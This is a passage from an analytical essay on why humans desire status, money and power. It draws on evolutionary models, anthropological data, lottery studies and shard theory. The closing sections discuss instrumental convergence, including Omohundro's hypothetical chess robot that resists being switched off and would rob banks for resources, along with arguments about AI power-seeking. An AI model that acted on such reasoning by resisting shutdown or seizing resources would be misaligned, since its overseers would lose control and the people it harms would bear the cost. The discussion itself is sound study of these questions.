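| 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuses and misses a gain of 5 | Refuses, correctly |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | Accepts, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Accepts, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | Accepts, correctly | Accepts and loses 4 |

A person with poor foresight but the right built-in want, such as a want for alliances, chooses as well as someone with full foresight, even without knowing why alliances are good. Someone with full foresight does best with no built-in want.

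Suppose these two people move to a city where the police settle quarrels and shops supply food, so that an alliance no longer adds to their fitness. The person with full foresight now values it at 0 and stops giving gifts. The other person may also see that it has no practical use, but still values it at 8 and keeps giving up 5 in gifts for it, much as people keep putting saccharin in their coffee.

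The example is simple because the person always underestimates an alliance's advantage by the same 8 units. In the full model, the error in close decisions matters, not the average error. Suppose instead an alliance's true advantage, after subtracting any losses it brings, is always 4 units plus half the advantage the person sees. An alliance that looks 20 units better than none is really only 14 better, so someone who mostly meets attractive offers will usually overrate them. But an alliance that looks 4 units worse than none is really 2 units better, so the person wrongly refuses it. The best built-in want is again 8. It corrects the close decisions and does little harm elsewhere, because the person would accept the attractive offers anyway.

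Natural selection should also make wants stronger where people have poorer information. For example, people can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people rarely have reliable grounds for thinking that not blinking is a good idea.

A want can also be more useful if it grows stronger when its object is within reach. A hunter's belief that a particular trip is too dangerous is probably sound. The belief that food is plentiful and a meal can wait is less trustworthy, because famine can follow many good years. If the desire for steak is especially strong when the steak is on the table, the hunter can act on the first belief and skip the trip, but will tend to eat the meal despite the second. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people find cashews harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. If the desire for rank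 works in a similar way, some people who never plan to lead will still find it hard to turn down an offer of office.

### Too few children to learn from

Robson argues that people can't make up for poor foresight by trying different ways of living and keeping the one that produces the most children, because nobody has enough children to learn much from the results.

Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, while option B has the opposite probabilities. Someone tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. This person settles on B one time in three and has 1.56 children on average. Someone with an inborn preference for A always chooses A and has 1.67 on average. If we ignore the trials and assume the two types start equally common, the type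 with the inborn preference would be about twice as numerous as the other after ten generations.

Status is even harder to learn about in this way, because its effects may take decades to appear. A reputation a man earns at 20 may help his children find partners when he is 45, and he cannot see what would have happened without it.

Robson compares a person's desires to the way a chess program such as Deep Blue scores positions. The program can look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it awards points for the pieces that remain and for features of the position. The points might come from analyzing many finished games to see how much each piece contributes to the chance of winning. A program that could follow every line of play to the end would not need to give a queen any points, though it would still capture queens when that helped it win.

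*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) generalizes the argument. In its model, a person's reproductive success depends on their actions and on the state of the world. Some facts about the world have stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food supplies energy. Others are local, such as the position and strength of prey. A person who knew both kinds of fact would reproduce most successfully by wanting only offspring. If desires could change with every local fact, selection could instead produce an automaton that always wanted to do whatever was best for its reproductive success. Rayo and Robson consider both cases unrealistic, and study a person who knows only the local facts and whose desires do not change with them.

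Rayo and Robson prove that under certain assumptions, such as that doing more of one thing never makes another less worthwhile, this person will always make the best choice if they have both a desire for offspring and a separate want for each kind of act. The strength of these wants depends on what the long evolutionary past has established. Smell may be an example. The compatibility of two partners' immune systems affects their children's health. People don't know whether a possible partner's immune system is compatible with their own, but compatible partners seem to smell good to them. Rayo and Robson also cite a list of things people want as ends, including food, sex and prestige. They treat money as the most obvious example of something people want only as a means.

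Both models assume that people want reproductive success as well as other things. They explain why people want things besides descendants, but not why so few people seem to want as many descendants as possible. The order in which mental abilities evolved may partly explain this. Robson assumes that desires came before high intelligence, because the brain's reward centres lie in its evolutionarily older parts. If so, animals wanted food, and perhaps rank, long before any of them could understand what a descendant was.

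Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis* that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking them into account gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The models also show only which desires would have been useful under their assumptions, and do not measure what our ancestors could foresee.

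### Comparison with other people

Status is relative, so to explain why people want it, one also has to explain why they compare themselves with others. *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) models people whose satisfaction with what they have depends on what others have. In the model, selection builds this comparison into their preferences because comparing makes up for incomplete information about the environment. For example, if a neighbour keeps coming home with more meat, there may be more game nearby than one had thought, and someone discontented with a smaller share will go and look for it. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2005) published a correction to the paper under the same title. Rayo and Robson also derive a "keeping up with the Joneses" effect from their own model.

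Wanting to keep up with the neighbours is different from wanting their respect, and more different still from wanting command over them. Someone who envies a neighbour's meat might be content once both families had plenty, but a group cannot give everyone high rank. Robson wrote in 2001 that a biological origin for concern with status seemed very plausible, but that nobody had yet given a definitive account. Later work has kept the general theory of desires but has not obviously filled this gap. Robson and Robalino repeat the argument about small numbers of children, and Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026) has a chapter on the evolution of utility functions but none with status in its title.

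### Whether status led to more children

A desire for status could have spread in this way only if status helped ancestors to reproduce. The broadest evidence on this comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included the number of wives or affairs, births, child deaths and surviving children.

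The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was weak, at 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). Differences in status account for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success, but a small advantage can have a large effect if it recurs over thousands of generations.

Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, and status is linked to reproductive success even among foragers, many of whom work hard to keep one another equal. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, which was clearly above zero. It was 0.17 among people who tend garden plots, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and draught animals, and 0.29 among herders. These differences were not significant, and the figure for herders came from only 15 associations. The results don't support the idea that status brought little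 advantage until farming and herding made large differences in wealth possible, though they don't prove that status mattered equally everywhere.

Political influence was also associated with reproductive success about as strongly as strength or wealth was. Marriage customs mattered more, since the association between status and surviving children was about 0.30 where men could have several wives and 0.19 where they could not. Results also differed between similar societies. The Yanomamo and the Waorani both live by gardening in Amazonia, but Yanomamo men who had killed had more surviving children than other men, while Waorani warriors did not.

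For comparison, von Rueden and Jaeggi analysed data on male rank and mating success in nonhuman primates, and found a much stronger association of 0.80. (This figure is on a transformed scale, Fisher's Z, and corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. For small values such as 0.19, the two scales are nearly the same.) The human association with mating success alone was only about 0.20 in societies where men could have several wives, so the gap is not only due to the human figure covering several kinds of outcome. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the association is weaker in humans because people depend more on one another for food, followers can unite against a dominant man, and women may have more choice of partner. If the common ancestors of humans and other primates also gained a lot from rank, some of the human desire for it may be older than our species.

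### Dominance and prestige among the Tsimane

*Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan, 2011) examined how status leads to more children among the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in lowland Bolivia. The study compared dominant men, who were likely to win a one-on-one fight, with prestigious men, who had influence across the community. Both groups had more surviving children within marriage and more extramarital affairs. Both also received support from allies and deference from competitors, but other people did not give them more food.

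Tsimane men benefited from being feared as well as from being admired, but only prestige went with lower mortality among their children. Prestigious men also married women who had their first child earlier, which seemed to be the strongest link between status and reproduction. In UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, von Rueden adds that prestigious men could count on more allies and cooperative partners. The Tsimane are fairly egalitarian, so status can evidently matter for reproduction even where differences in wealth are small.

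Both studies cover only men. Von Rueden found it difficult to interview Tsimane women, who tend to be shy around men outside their family. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of the wider research programme, describes women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important. Women also desire status, and evidence about men's wives and affairs cannot explain why. Women may have gained from status in other ways, or they may have inherited a desire that selection favoured mainly in men.

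The studies also report correlations. A healthy man with many relatives may find it easier both to gain influence and to raise children, even if influence itself doesn't help him raise them. Von Rueden points out that people cannot easily change their status, because some start life with a stronger body, a larger family or more charm. A desire for status could have spread only if the people who wanted it more gained more of it and had more children as a result. Neither study measured how much the men wanted status. A survey of living men can also miss the harm ambition does, because it leaves out those who died in fights over rank.

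Finally, present-day societies are only a rough substitute for ancestral ones. Contact with Christianity partly explains why some of the foragers and gardeners in the larger study had only one wife. Modern foragers may also be more equal than their ancestors because other people have pushed them onto poor land, in which case status could have mattered more in the past. The evidence makes it likely that status helped ancestral men have children, but it doesn't show how much it helped.

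### What an inborn want for status implies

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an inborn want for status would have been useless or harmful to ancestors who could foresee everything that status would bring them. If people do have such a want, it is evidence that their ancestors' foresight fell short, at least when the decision was close.

Ancestors with better foresight might have pursued status just as hard, but only as a means. Suppose an alliance is worth 10 units. A person who foresees all 10 works for it as hard as a person who foresees only 2 but also wants the alliance for its own sake, as if that were worth another 8. Only the second person keeps working for it after the benefits have gone. The human desire for status is therefore weak evidence of what a mind with better foresight would seek. Such a mind's reasons for seeking power would have to come from its own goals and circumstances.

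This inference is weaker where other people respond to a person's desires. In the model, a single agent faces an environment that does not react to what the agent wants. Robson mentions a different view, from the economist Robert Frank, that emotions serve as commitments. For example, people may insult a man less if they know he will avenge any insult, even when he can see that revenge will leave him worse off. A desire for respect could then spread among people with excellent foresight, because it changes how others treat them.

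## How people come to want new kinds of resources

Food, allies and rank are older than our species, so natural selection had time to build wants for them. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006), however, dates the origin of money to roughly the last 3,000 years, which is too recent for people to have evolved much of an adaptation to it. People who grow up without money also take to it quickly when they move to a society that uses it, and no other animal's behaviour obviously resembles the pursuit of it. Money here means anything people use to make exchanges, state prices and store value, whether shells, coins or figures in a bank's computer.

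A person could come to want it in three ways:

- Through an inborn want. Money may set off a desire that evolved for something else, as saccharin sets off the taste for sugar.
- Through a learned value. Money has come before so many rewards in the person's life that getting it now feels good in itself.
- Through reasoning from means to ends. The person wants a house, knows that houses cost money, and therefore wants money.

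People want money purely as a means to other things only when that desire comes from reasoning. If it is inborn or comes from a learned value, they want money at least partly for its own sake. Most people who work for a wage probably have some mixture of these motives, which makes the sources hard to tell apart in ordinary life.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley compare two explanations of why people want money. In Tool Theory, people want money only for what it buys, much as they want bricks for shelter without having an inborn liking for bricks. In Drug Theory, money also acts on motives that evolved for other things, so it can attract people even when it does them no good.

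"Drug" is a metaphor for any stimulus that motivates like a natural reward but doesn't increase fitness in the same way. Male grayling butterflies will pursue a cardboard disk as if it were a female, and greylag geese will brood an Easter egg. The stimulus need not look or taste like the natural reward. Written pornography, for example, arouses only readers who understand the words. Lea and Webley call money a "cognitive drug" of the same type.

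"Money as Tool, Money as Drug" draws on many small findings to argue against a pure Tool Theory, in which people want money only for what they can exchange it for. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. After a decade of inflation, people in Britain remembered coins as larger when they were given the coins' old names than when they were given the new decimal names for the identical coins. People also respond partly to the face value of a sum, not only to what it will buy. Young British adults thought money was an unsuitable present for their mothers, and a book token is often a more acceptable gift than cash, although cash is more flexible. In a brain-imaging experiment, the prospect of immediate money activated regions that respond to immediate reward, even though the money came as tokens for an online bookshop and any book would take days to arrive.

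Much of this is weak evidence about motive. People can misjudge the size of a coin without wanting it, and someone who uses money purely as a tool can still understand that cash makes a present look like a payment. The bookshop result is more direct evidence, because the token itself seems to have been rewarding. But people are also pleased by a job offer or a good exam result, which does not show that they would want either if it brought no further benefit. Lea and Webley accept that a more elaborate Tool Theory might explain everything on their list.

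Drug Theory holds that money imitates a natural reward, and Lea and Webley suggest two candidates for that reward, both of which they call speculative. One is the pleasure of exchange. In a long-lived species whose members know one another, individuals can benefit from helping unrelated others who will return the help later. Having many such partners gives protection in hard times, so selection may have made exchange enjoyable. Money could then produce the same enjoyment even when there is nothing useful to trade. This explanation requires trade, or something close to it, to be very old. Lea and Webley cite the writer Matt Ridley for the view that trade is as old as our species, but most anthropologists date it later.

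Lea and Webley's other candidate is play with small objects. Children like to collect and carry things that fit in the hand, as coins do. If this mattered much, money should lose some of its attraction when it becomes a figure on a screen. Lea and Webley do predict that people will manage such abstract money less well, and they cite stories of people who cannot control their card spending. But that prediction is about spending, and people do not seem to work less hard for a salary paid by bank transfer, so object play probably explains little of the effort adults put into earning.

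The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in a comment printed with Lea and Webley's article, doubts that the desire for money needs a specific instinct behind it. He argues that neither trade nor play explains why coins look bigger to people than they are. He thinks people get an emotional reward from winning things that are hard to get, and that money is an especially good prize because its usefulness sets it apart from arbitrary goals. Several of his acquaintances admitted being tempted to drive uneconomically far for cheaper petrol, just to feel they had won. On this account, income that has become completely predictable should stop being exciting, even though it still pays the bills.

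The philosopher Joseph Agassi argues that most people desire the options that money represents, and that this desire for as many options as possible is more basic than the desire for money. If so, the love of money is a special case of a desire for power in the broad sense. The idea is plausible, but the lottery answers in Bain and Bongiorno's survey count against a strong form of it, since most respondents chose a limited sum when a larger one would have cost them nothing.

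An inborn desire can also lead people to pursue money even if money doesn't trigger that desire directly. If people want respect for its own sake, and their neighbours respect the rich, they can work out that a larger income would help them get it. They then want money as a means to respect, but the desire for respect is inborn and has no obvious limit.

### How a means turns into an end

The idea that people can learn to love money for itself is older than experimental psychology. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observes that money in itself is no more attractive than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that its only worth is in what it buys. Yet he adds that people often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and that this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill explains this by association. Money has so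 often accompanied the satisfaction of other wishes that the thought of it becomes pleasant by itself.

Mill says the same of power and fame, except that they seem to bring some immediate pleasure of their own, which money does not. But he thinks their strongest attraction is that they help us fulfill nearly all our other wishes, and the association with so many wishes makes the desire for them so intense.

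Mill wanted to show that people desire only happiness, so he described money as part of a person's happiness once that person loves it for itself. In *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore said this plainly contradicts Mill's claim that people desire only pleasure. The objection is serious for Mill's ethics, but it doesn't refute his observation that people can come to love money for itself.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a mechanism, which Lea and Webley summarize, for how people come to want new resources such as money. When a signal or token regularly accompanies a natural reward such as food, it becomes rewarding itself. A token that accompanies only food should attract an animal mainly when the animal is hungry. Money accompanies food, drink, warmth, entertainment and much else, so its effect doesn't depend on the person lacking any one of them.

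This is a learned counterpart to instrumental convergence. Something that helps with many different aims will come before many different rewards, so a person will learn to value it strongly without ever having reasoned about its general usefulness. The same process should lead people to value a senior position, a good reputation or many contacts.

Association explains how the value arises, but not why it lasts after the rewards stop. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. For example, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A businessman "long since secure economically" works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. Allport also mentions the miser who learned thrift when he was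 poor and grows more miserly after he no longer needs to save.

Allport backs up these stories with experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often still performed it when they were full. Rats trained to follow a long, difficult path kept taking it for a time even after they had learned an easier one. One experimenter put an irritant on rats' ears, and a month after the experiment began the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the new pace after the bonus ended.

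These cases show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but they are weaker evidence about wanting. A rat that takes the old path may only be repeating a routine, whereas the businessman invents new plans and overcomes new obstacles. The persistence may also be temporary. Allport acknowledges that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food no longer follows it.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a sharper objection to an earlier version of the theory. If means turn into motives through practice, people's most practised habits should motivate them most, but hardly anyone is passionate about getting dressed. Allport answers that only unfinished skills and interests become motives in this way. People learning to drive are eager to do it, but once they are experienced they drive to get somewhere. Scholars and craftsmen stay motivated for life because their work is never complete.

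Allport's answer suggests that wealth and position are much more likely to turn from means into ends than a routine task such as tying one's shoelaces, because a fortune can always be larger and a business or political career always has another stage. But the human evidence is largely anecdotal, and other motives could explain most of the anecdotes. A businessman, for example, may want his competitors' admiration, or he may still fear poverty.

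### From rewards to plans

Neither Mill nor Allport explains in any detail how a learned liking comes to guide a long plan. Two more recent theories try to, both from AI safety researchers who looked to the human brain for a working example.

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope published in 2022, starts from reinforcement, the strengthening of whatever led to a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's inborn reward circuitry responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In similar situations, those thoughts become more likely to occur and to affect what the person does. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard. It is a heuristic tied to certain situations,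 and they think human values consist of many shards.

Their main example, retold in a later post called *Shard Theory*, is a baby who likes juice. At first, reward strengthens the act of grabbing a juice pouch within reach. Later it strengthens moving around to find a pouch, and then working out where one might be. Meanwhile, the baby's brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict what it will see and hear. Once that model includes juice pouches, the juice-seeking heuristic no longer needs a pouch in view. It can respond to the idea of one in the next room, and favour any plan that, according to the model, ends with juice.

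Several shards are usually active at once, and they may favour different plans. Turner and Pope describe them as bidding, meaning that each shard makes some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely. A tired child who wants both juice and her father's company may decide to ask him to bring her the juice.

The theory also applies to money. Suppose a girl gets a coin for sweeping the yard and buys a sweet with it. The reward strengthens whatever led up to it, including noticing the coin, keeping it and doing the chore. After many such purchases, her model of the world includes the concept of money, and plans that lead to money appeal to her before she has thought of anything to buy. As an adult she can come to like a bank balance she never touches, because her liking is attached to the concept of money rather than the feel of a coin. That liking may also remain tied to certain settings,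 so that she thinks about money at work but not at a friend's sickbed.

In this account, people acquire a value through association and use reasoning to find ways to serve it. A learned value can also affect which plans occur to them. On the podcast AXRP, Pope distinguishes this from preferring one plan to another after thinking of both. People who want to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters carrying her out, without first considering and rejecting an explosion that throws out her body. Someone who has spent years in business might likewise think of a way to sell an invention before thinking of giving it away.

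According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the neocortex and the striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts their results, but it can do little at birth. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly inborn. It produces reflexes and sends the learning part signals of what is good and bad.

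This makes any want for something modern hard to explain. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but the steering part contains no concept of a scientist, and nothing in it specifies in advance which brain cells will come to represent one. Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering part, using whatever patterns in the learning part help to predict it. If thoughts of professional embarrassment have regularly come before an inborn signal of distress, the assessor for that signal begins to respond to the thought alone. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

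Money would become attractive in the same way. The steering part contains no information about banknotes, but an assessor can learn that thoughts of being paid usually come before something pleasant. Because the assessor keeps comparing its predictions with what happens, the attraction should shrink if money stops leading to anything good. Allport's independent motives would therefore need another explanation, such as an inborn social reward that the miser or the businessman still receives.

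Some biological evidence supports the division. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the inborn detail. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and prompt the animal to seek company. But according to the essay in Asterisk, nobody has fully worked out how the Thought Assessors would operate or how particular social instincts connect to them.

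Turner and Pope agree with Byrnes that much of the brain starts out with little content and learns from inborn rewards. They emphasize how crude those rewards can be, while Byrnes expects many specific ones, including social rewards. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* names Tooby and Cosmides among the likely opponents of this shared view, because evolutionary psychologists generally expect the cortex to contain many inborn, specialized mechanisms. Twin studies find that genes explain part of the differences in people's political attitudes. Genes could do this by affecting what people find rewarding or how they learn, without anyone inheriting a concept of a political party. A love of money could be heritable in the same way, even if people have no inborn instinct for money.

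Byrnes also holds that reasoning alone can never produce a desire. A game-playing program such as MuZero learns from a reward that its programmers define. If that reward is always zero, the program will keep making random moves however well it can plan. By the same argument, someone who comes to want money purely by reasoning must already want something else, and that desire must eventually trace back to an inborn reward.

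### What each route predicts

The three routes should produce different behaviour when the resource becomes useless, when someone has plenty of it, and when people encounter a new form of it.

| Route | The resource loses its use | The person has plenty | The setting is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn want | Pursuit continues while the old cues are present | Pursuit continues unless the inborn want has a limit, as hunger does | People want whatever gives the same cues, useful or not |
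| Learned value | Pursuit continues for a time, or indefinitely if Allport is right | Pursuit continues, though the person no longer needs more | People want things that they class with the old resource; other things attract them only after bringing rewards |
| Reasoning | Pursuit stops once the person learns of the change | Pursuit weakens as more money adds less to the person's ends | People want whatever serves their ends as soon as they understand it |

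If people want money because they reason that it is useful, they should stop wanting a currency when it loses its value. Lea and Webley report that people mostly do lose interest very fast. They add that the loss of interest is rarely total and that stories of people clinging to worthless notes are common, but keeping a few old notes shows much less interest in them than working for them would.

Lea and Webley see more support for Drug Theory in people's loyalty to money in general. Decades of high inflation in Latin America and Africa made people lose interest in their local currencies but not in dollars. After the Soviet Union ended and the rouble collapsed, many Russian industries returned to barter, while people in Central Europe switched to dollars and German marks, which were easier to get there. A learned value attached to the general concept of money would produce this pattern, but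 so would practical judgment, because dollars are more convenient than barter.

Evidence from new forms of money also suggests that people first come to want a new resource through reasoning. Newcomers to a money economy learn to use money quickly, and prisoners of war have used cigarettes as currency. A prisoner can accept a cigarette to trade for bread without liking cigarettes. People do resist some new forms of money, such as the dollar coin that the United States introduced in 1979. They may have been attached to the old notes, although one analysis that Lea and Webley cite explains the rejection entirely by practical considerations.

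The effects of having plenty are harder to study, because people who become rich by their own efforts probably cared about money more than most to begin with. Lotteries avoid this problem by giving large sums to people at random.

### What lottery winners do

In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery between 1984 and 1988. The main sample had 237 winners of major prizes, paid in yearly instalments over 20 years, and 259 season-ticket holders who had won only $100 to $5,000. Participants gave the researchers access to Social Security records of their earnings for six years before and six years after the win. Among the major winners, chance determined the size of the prize, so differences in their later behaviour should mostly reflect how much they won.

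Winners earned about 11 cents less from work for each extra dollar of yearly prize money. The effect was larger for people between 55 and 65, and did not differ significantly between men and women. According to a summary of the study by J-PAL, a research network, there was no evidence that winners with no earnings before the prize became less willing to work.

The 43 biggest winners received an average of $160,000 a year in 1986 dollars, about nine times their average earnings in the year before the win. The share of them with any earnings fell from 70% in that year to 33% in the sixth year after the win. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, since many were near retirement age, and the share in the small-prize group also fell, from 69% to 57%. Still, the third of the biggest winners who had paid work in the sixth year earned about $20,600 each on average, so it cannot all have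 been token work.

The study is limited because only 42% of the major winners whom the researchers contacted replied, and because lottery players are not typical of the population. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used a large sample of Swedish lottery players and again relied on the random assignment of prizes. Winning caused a modest, immediate and lasting reduction in earnings. The reduction was quite similar across ages, levels of education and sexes, though winners cut their earnings more than their spouses did. In a model fitted to the results, an extra unit of unearned income lowers lifetime earnings by 0.17 units if received at age 20 and by 0.04 units if received at age 60, when fewer working years remain.

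The median Massachusetts lottery prize was $635,000, or about $32,000 a year for 20 years and nothing after that. A winner who wanted money only to live comfortably, including in old age, would have had good reason to keep working. So the fact that most winners kept earning, with only a modest fall in earnings, doesn't show that they wanted money for its own sake.

The biggest winners are more informative, because their prizes should have covered nearly any ordinary want. Their large drop in employment suggests that many of them had worked mainly for what the wages bought. Earnings alone don't show why the other third stayed. They may have loved money, but they may equally have wanted company, the respect that went with the job, or something to do. They may also have stayed out of habit, or because, like Allport's good workman, who cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, they cared about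 doing the work well.

After about ten years of payments, lottery winners had put roughly 16% of the money into general savings. People who loved money in Mill's sense, wanting to possess it more than to use it, would presumably have saved much more. A strong desire to accumulate is therefore unlikely to be common among lottery players, although this is weak evidence about people who choose careers in finance.

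A much larger fall in work would also be hard to interpret. People might have left their jobs to manage their investments, run for office or enjoy a higher rank in their neighbourhood, and researchers who looked only at wages would count all of them as less motivated. To separate the motives, researchers would need to change one reward at a time, for example by offering winners their old jobs with the same colleagues and title but no pay.

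### Aims larger than any ancestor's

Some people devote their lives to science, business or politics in the hope of changing the whole world, and a few try to affect what happens centuries or millennia from now. No ancestor left more children by caring about strangers on another continent or about the distant future, so selection cannot have rewarded aims on this scale. These aims give people a reason to keep seeking money and power even after they have enough for a good life, because someone who wants to end a disease everywhere, for example, can nearly always use more.

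An inborn want for respect partly explains why people come to want new kinds of resources. A forager probably cared about the opinions of a few hundred people at most, whereas a modern politician or scientist with the same want can win the admiration of millions. This want can also produce aims that extend beyond a person's death, because people admire a university's founder now for what the university may do in 300 years. It does not easily explain why some people give anonymously or work on problems that bring them no credit.

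Learned values could fill that gap. A child who finds it rewarding to comfort a crying friend may come to value something more general, such as people not suffering. This concept covers anyone in her model of the world, which grows to include people in other countries and future generations as she learns about them. Nothing that happens in the year 2500 can reward her, so if she cares about people living then, that value must have spread from cases close at hand. Shard theory allows for this because its heuristics attach to concepts, but it does not predict how far a value will spread. In most people, concern for the distant future seems to stay weak.

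Reasoning can then widen the aim further. Someone who already cares about a sick child nearby may see no relevant difference between that child and one far away, and decide to be consistent by caring about both. People also use reasoning to find the means, such as raising funds, gaining office or training successors. But reasoning could not have started the process, because the argument from consistency would not move a person who cared about nobody.

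The most likely explanation therefore combines all three routes. People learn a value that gives them a direction, then use reasoning to extend it and find ways to act on it. The approval of friends and colleagues keeps them going through years when the aim itself brings no reward. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could compare people who work on distant problems in public with others who do so in secret, and see which of them give up when their friends lose interest.

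Large results are not good evidence of large aims. Humans spread over nearly the whole planet without anyone planning it over centuries. It was enough for many individuals to explore a little further or make a slightly better tool, for reasons their neighbours would have understood. Deliberate long-range aims are probably much rarer, but they give people a stronger reason to accumulate resources. As Byrnes points out, effort spent on gaining future options takes time to bring benefits, so it makes most sense for someone who cares what the world will be like months or years from now.

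## Whether power is useful to agents that do not maximize

Someone who hopes to end a disease everywhere has a reason to gather money and influence that does not depend on how humans evolved. The thesis of instrumental convergence is roughly that nearly every aim supplies such a reason, so minds with no inherited desire for status should have one too. Many of its defenders assume that agents always choose the best action available. People do not, and trained agents may not either, so it matters how much of the thesis holds without that assumption.

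### The chess robot and the paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from change, and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he applies the idea to a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, adds that money would buy the robot chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

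The robot need not feel an urge, although the word "drive" suggests one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that filing a tax return helps most people with their other plans, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's 2012 version of the thesis is about reasons. Some things would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and an agent among equally strong rivals may gain nothing by trying to expand.

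An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to seek resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so if using extra resources has no downside, it will keep checking. It does this only because it cares about every tiny increase in its chance of success, and an agent content with a 99% chance would stop after a check or two.

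Omohundro doubts that agents will stay so easily satisfied. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never be better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it maximized expected utility, which is the average of the values it places on possible outcomes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Omohundro expects competition to push agents toward acting this way, and a self-improving AI to go further by removing weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

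The pressure to be consistent may be slight in practice. Omohundro himself says that competition only pushes agents to fix weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, and an agent that rarely meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistent preferences loses little by having them. Consistency also doesn't determine an agent's goals, since a person can consistently prefer a quiet life.

### Wanting money without robbing a bank

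Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together. Applied to power, they are:

- Goal Realization: power would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

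The philosopher David Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer do so in ways that greatly harm others. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

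The bank's money would be useful to both Thorstad and the chess robot. The robot robs the bank because it has only one goal and no competing concerns. Intelligence does not explain why Thorstad leaves the bank alone, and he would presumably still do so if he were smarter.

Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI systems seeking power, breaks such decisions into parts. In his example, an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company, and would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is now, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

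Suppose an employee who could steal money and flee rates her present life at 60, life on the run with the money at 100, and getting caught at 0. The lying and stealing take off 20 whether or not she is caught. If she has an even chance of getting caught, the theft is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to her, so she stays in her job. If she were certain to succeed, it would be worth 80, and she would steal. But if the dishonesty took off 50 instead of 20, she would stay honest even if she were certain to succeed. The money is equally useful to her in all three cases, but her choice also depends on the risk and on how much she minds the dishonesty.

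### What the theorems prove

Alex Turner, who later helped develop shard theory, tried with four colleagues to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which is a way of choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible over time.

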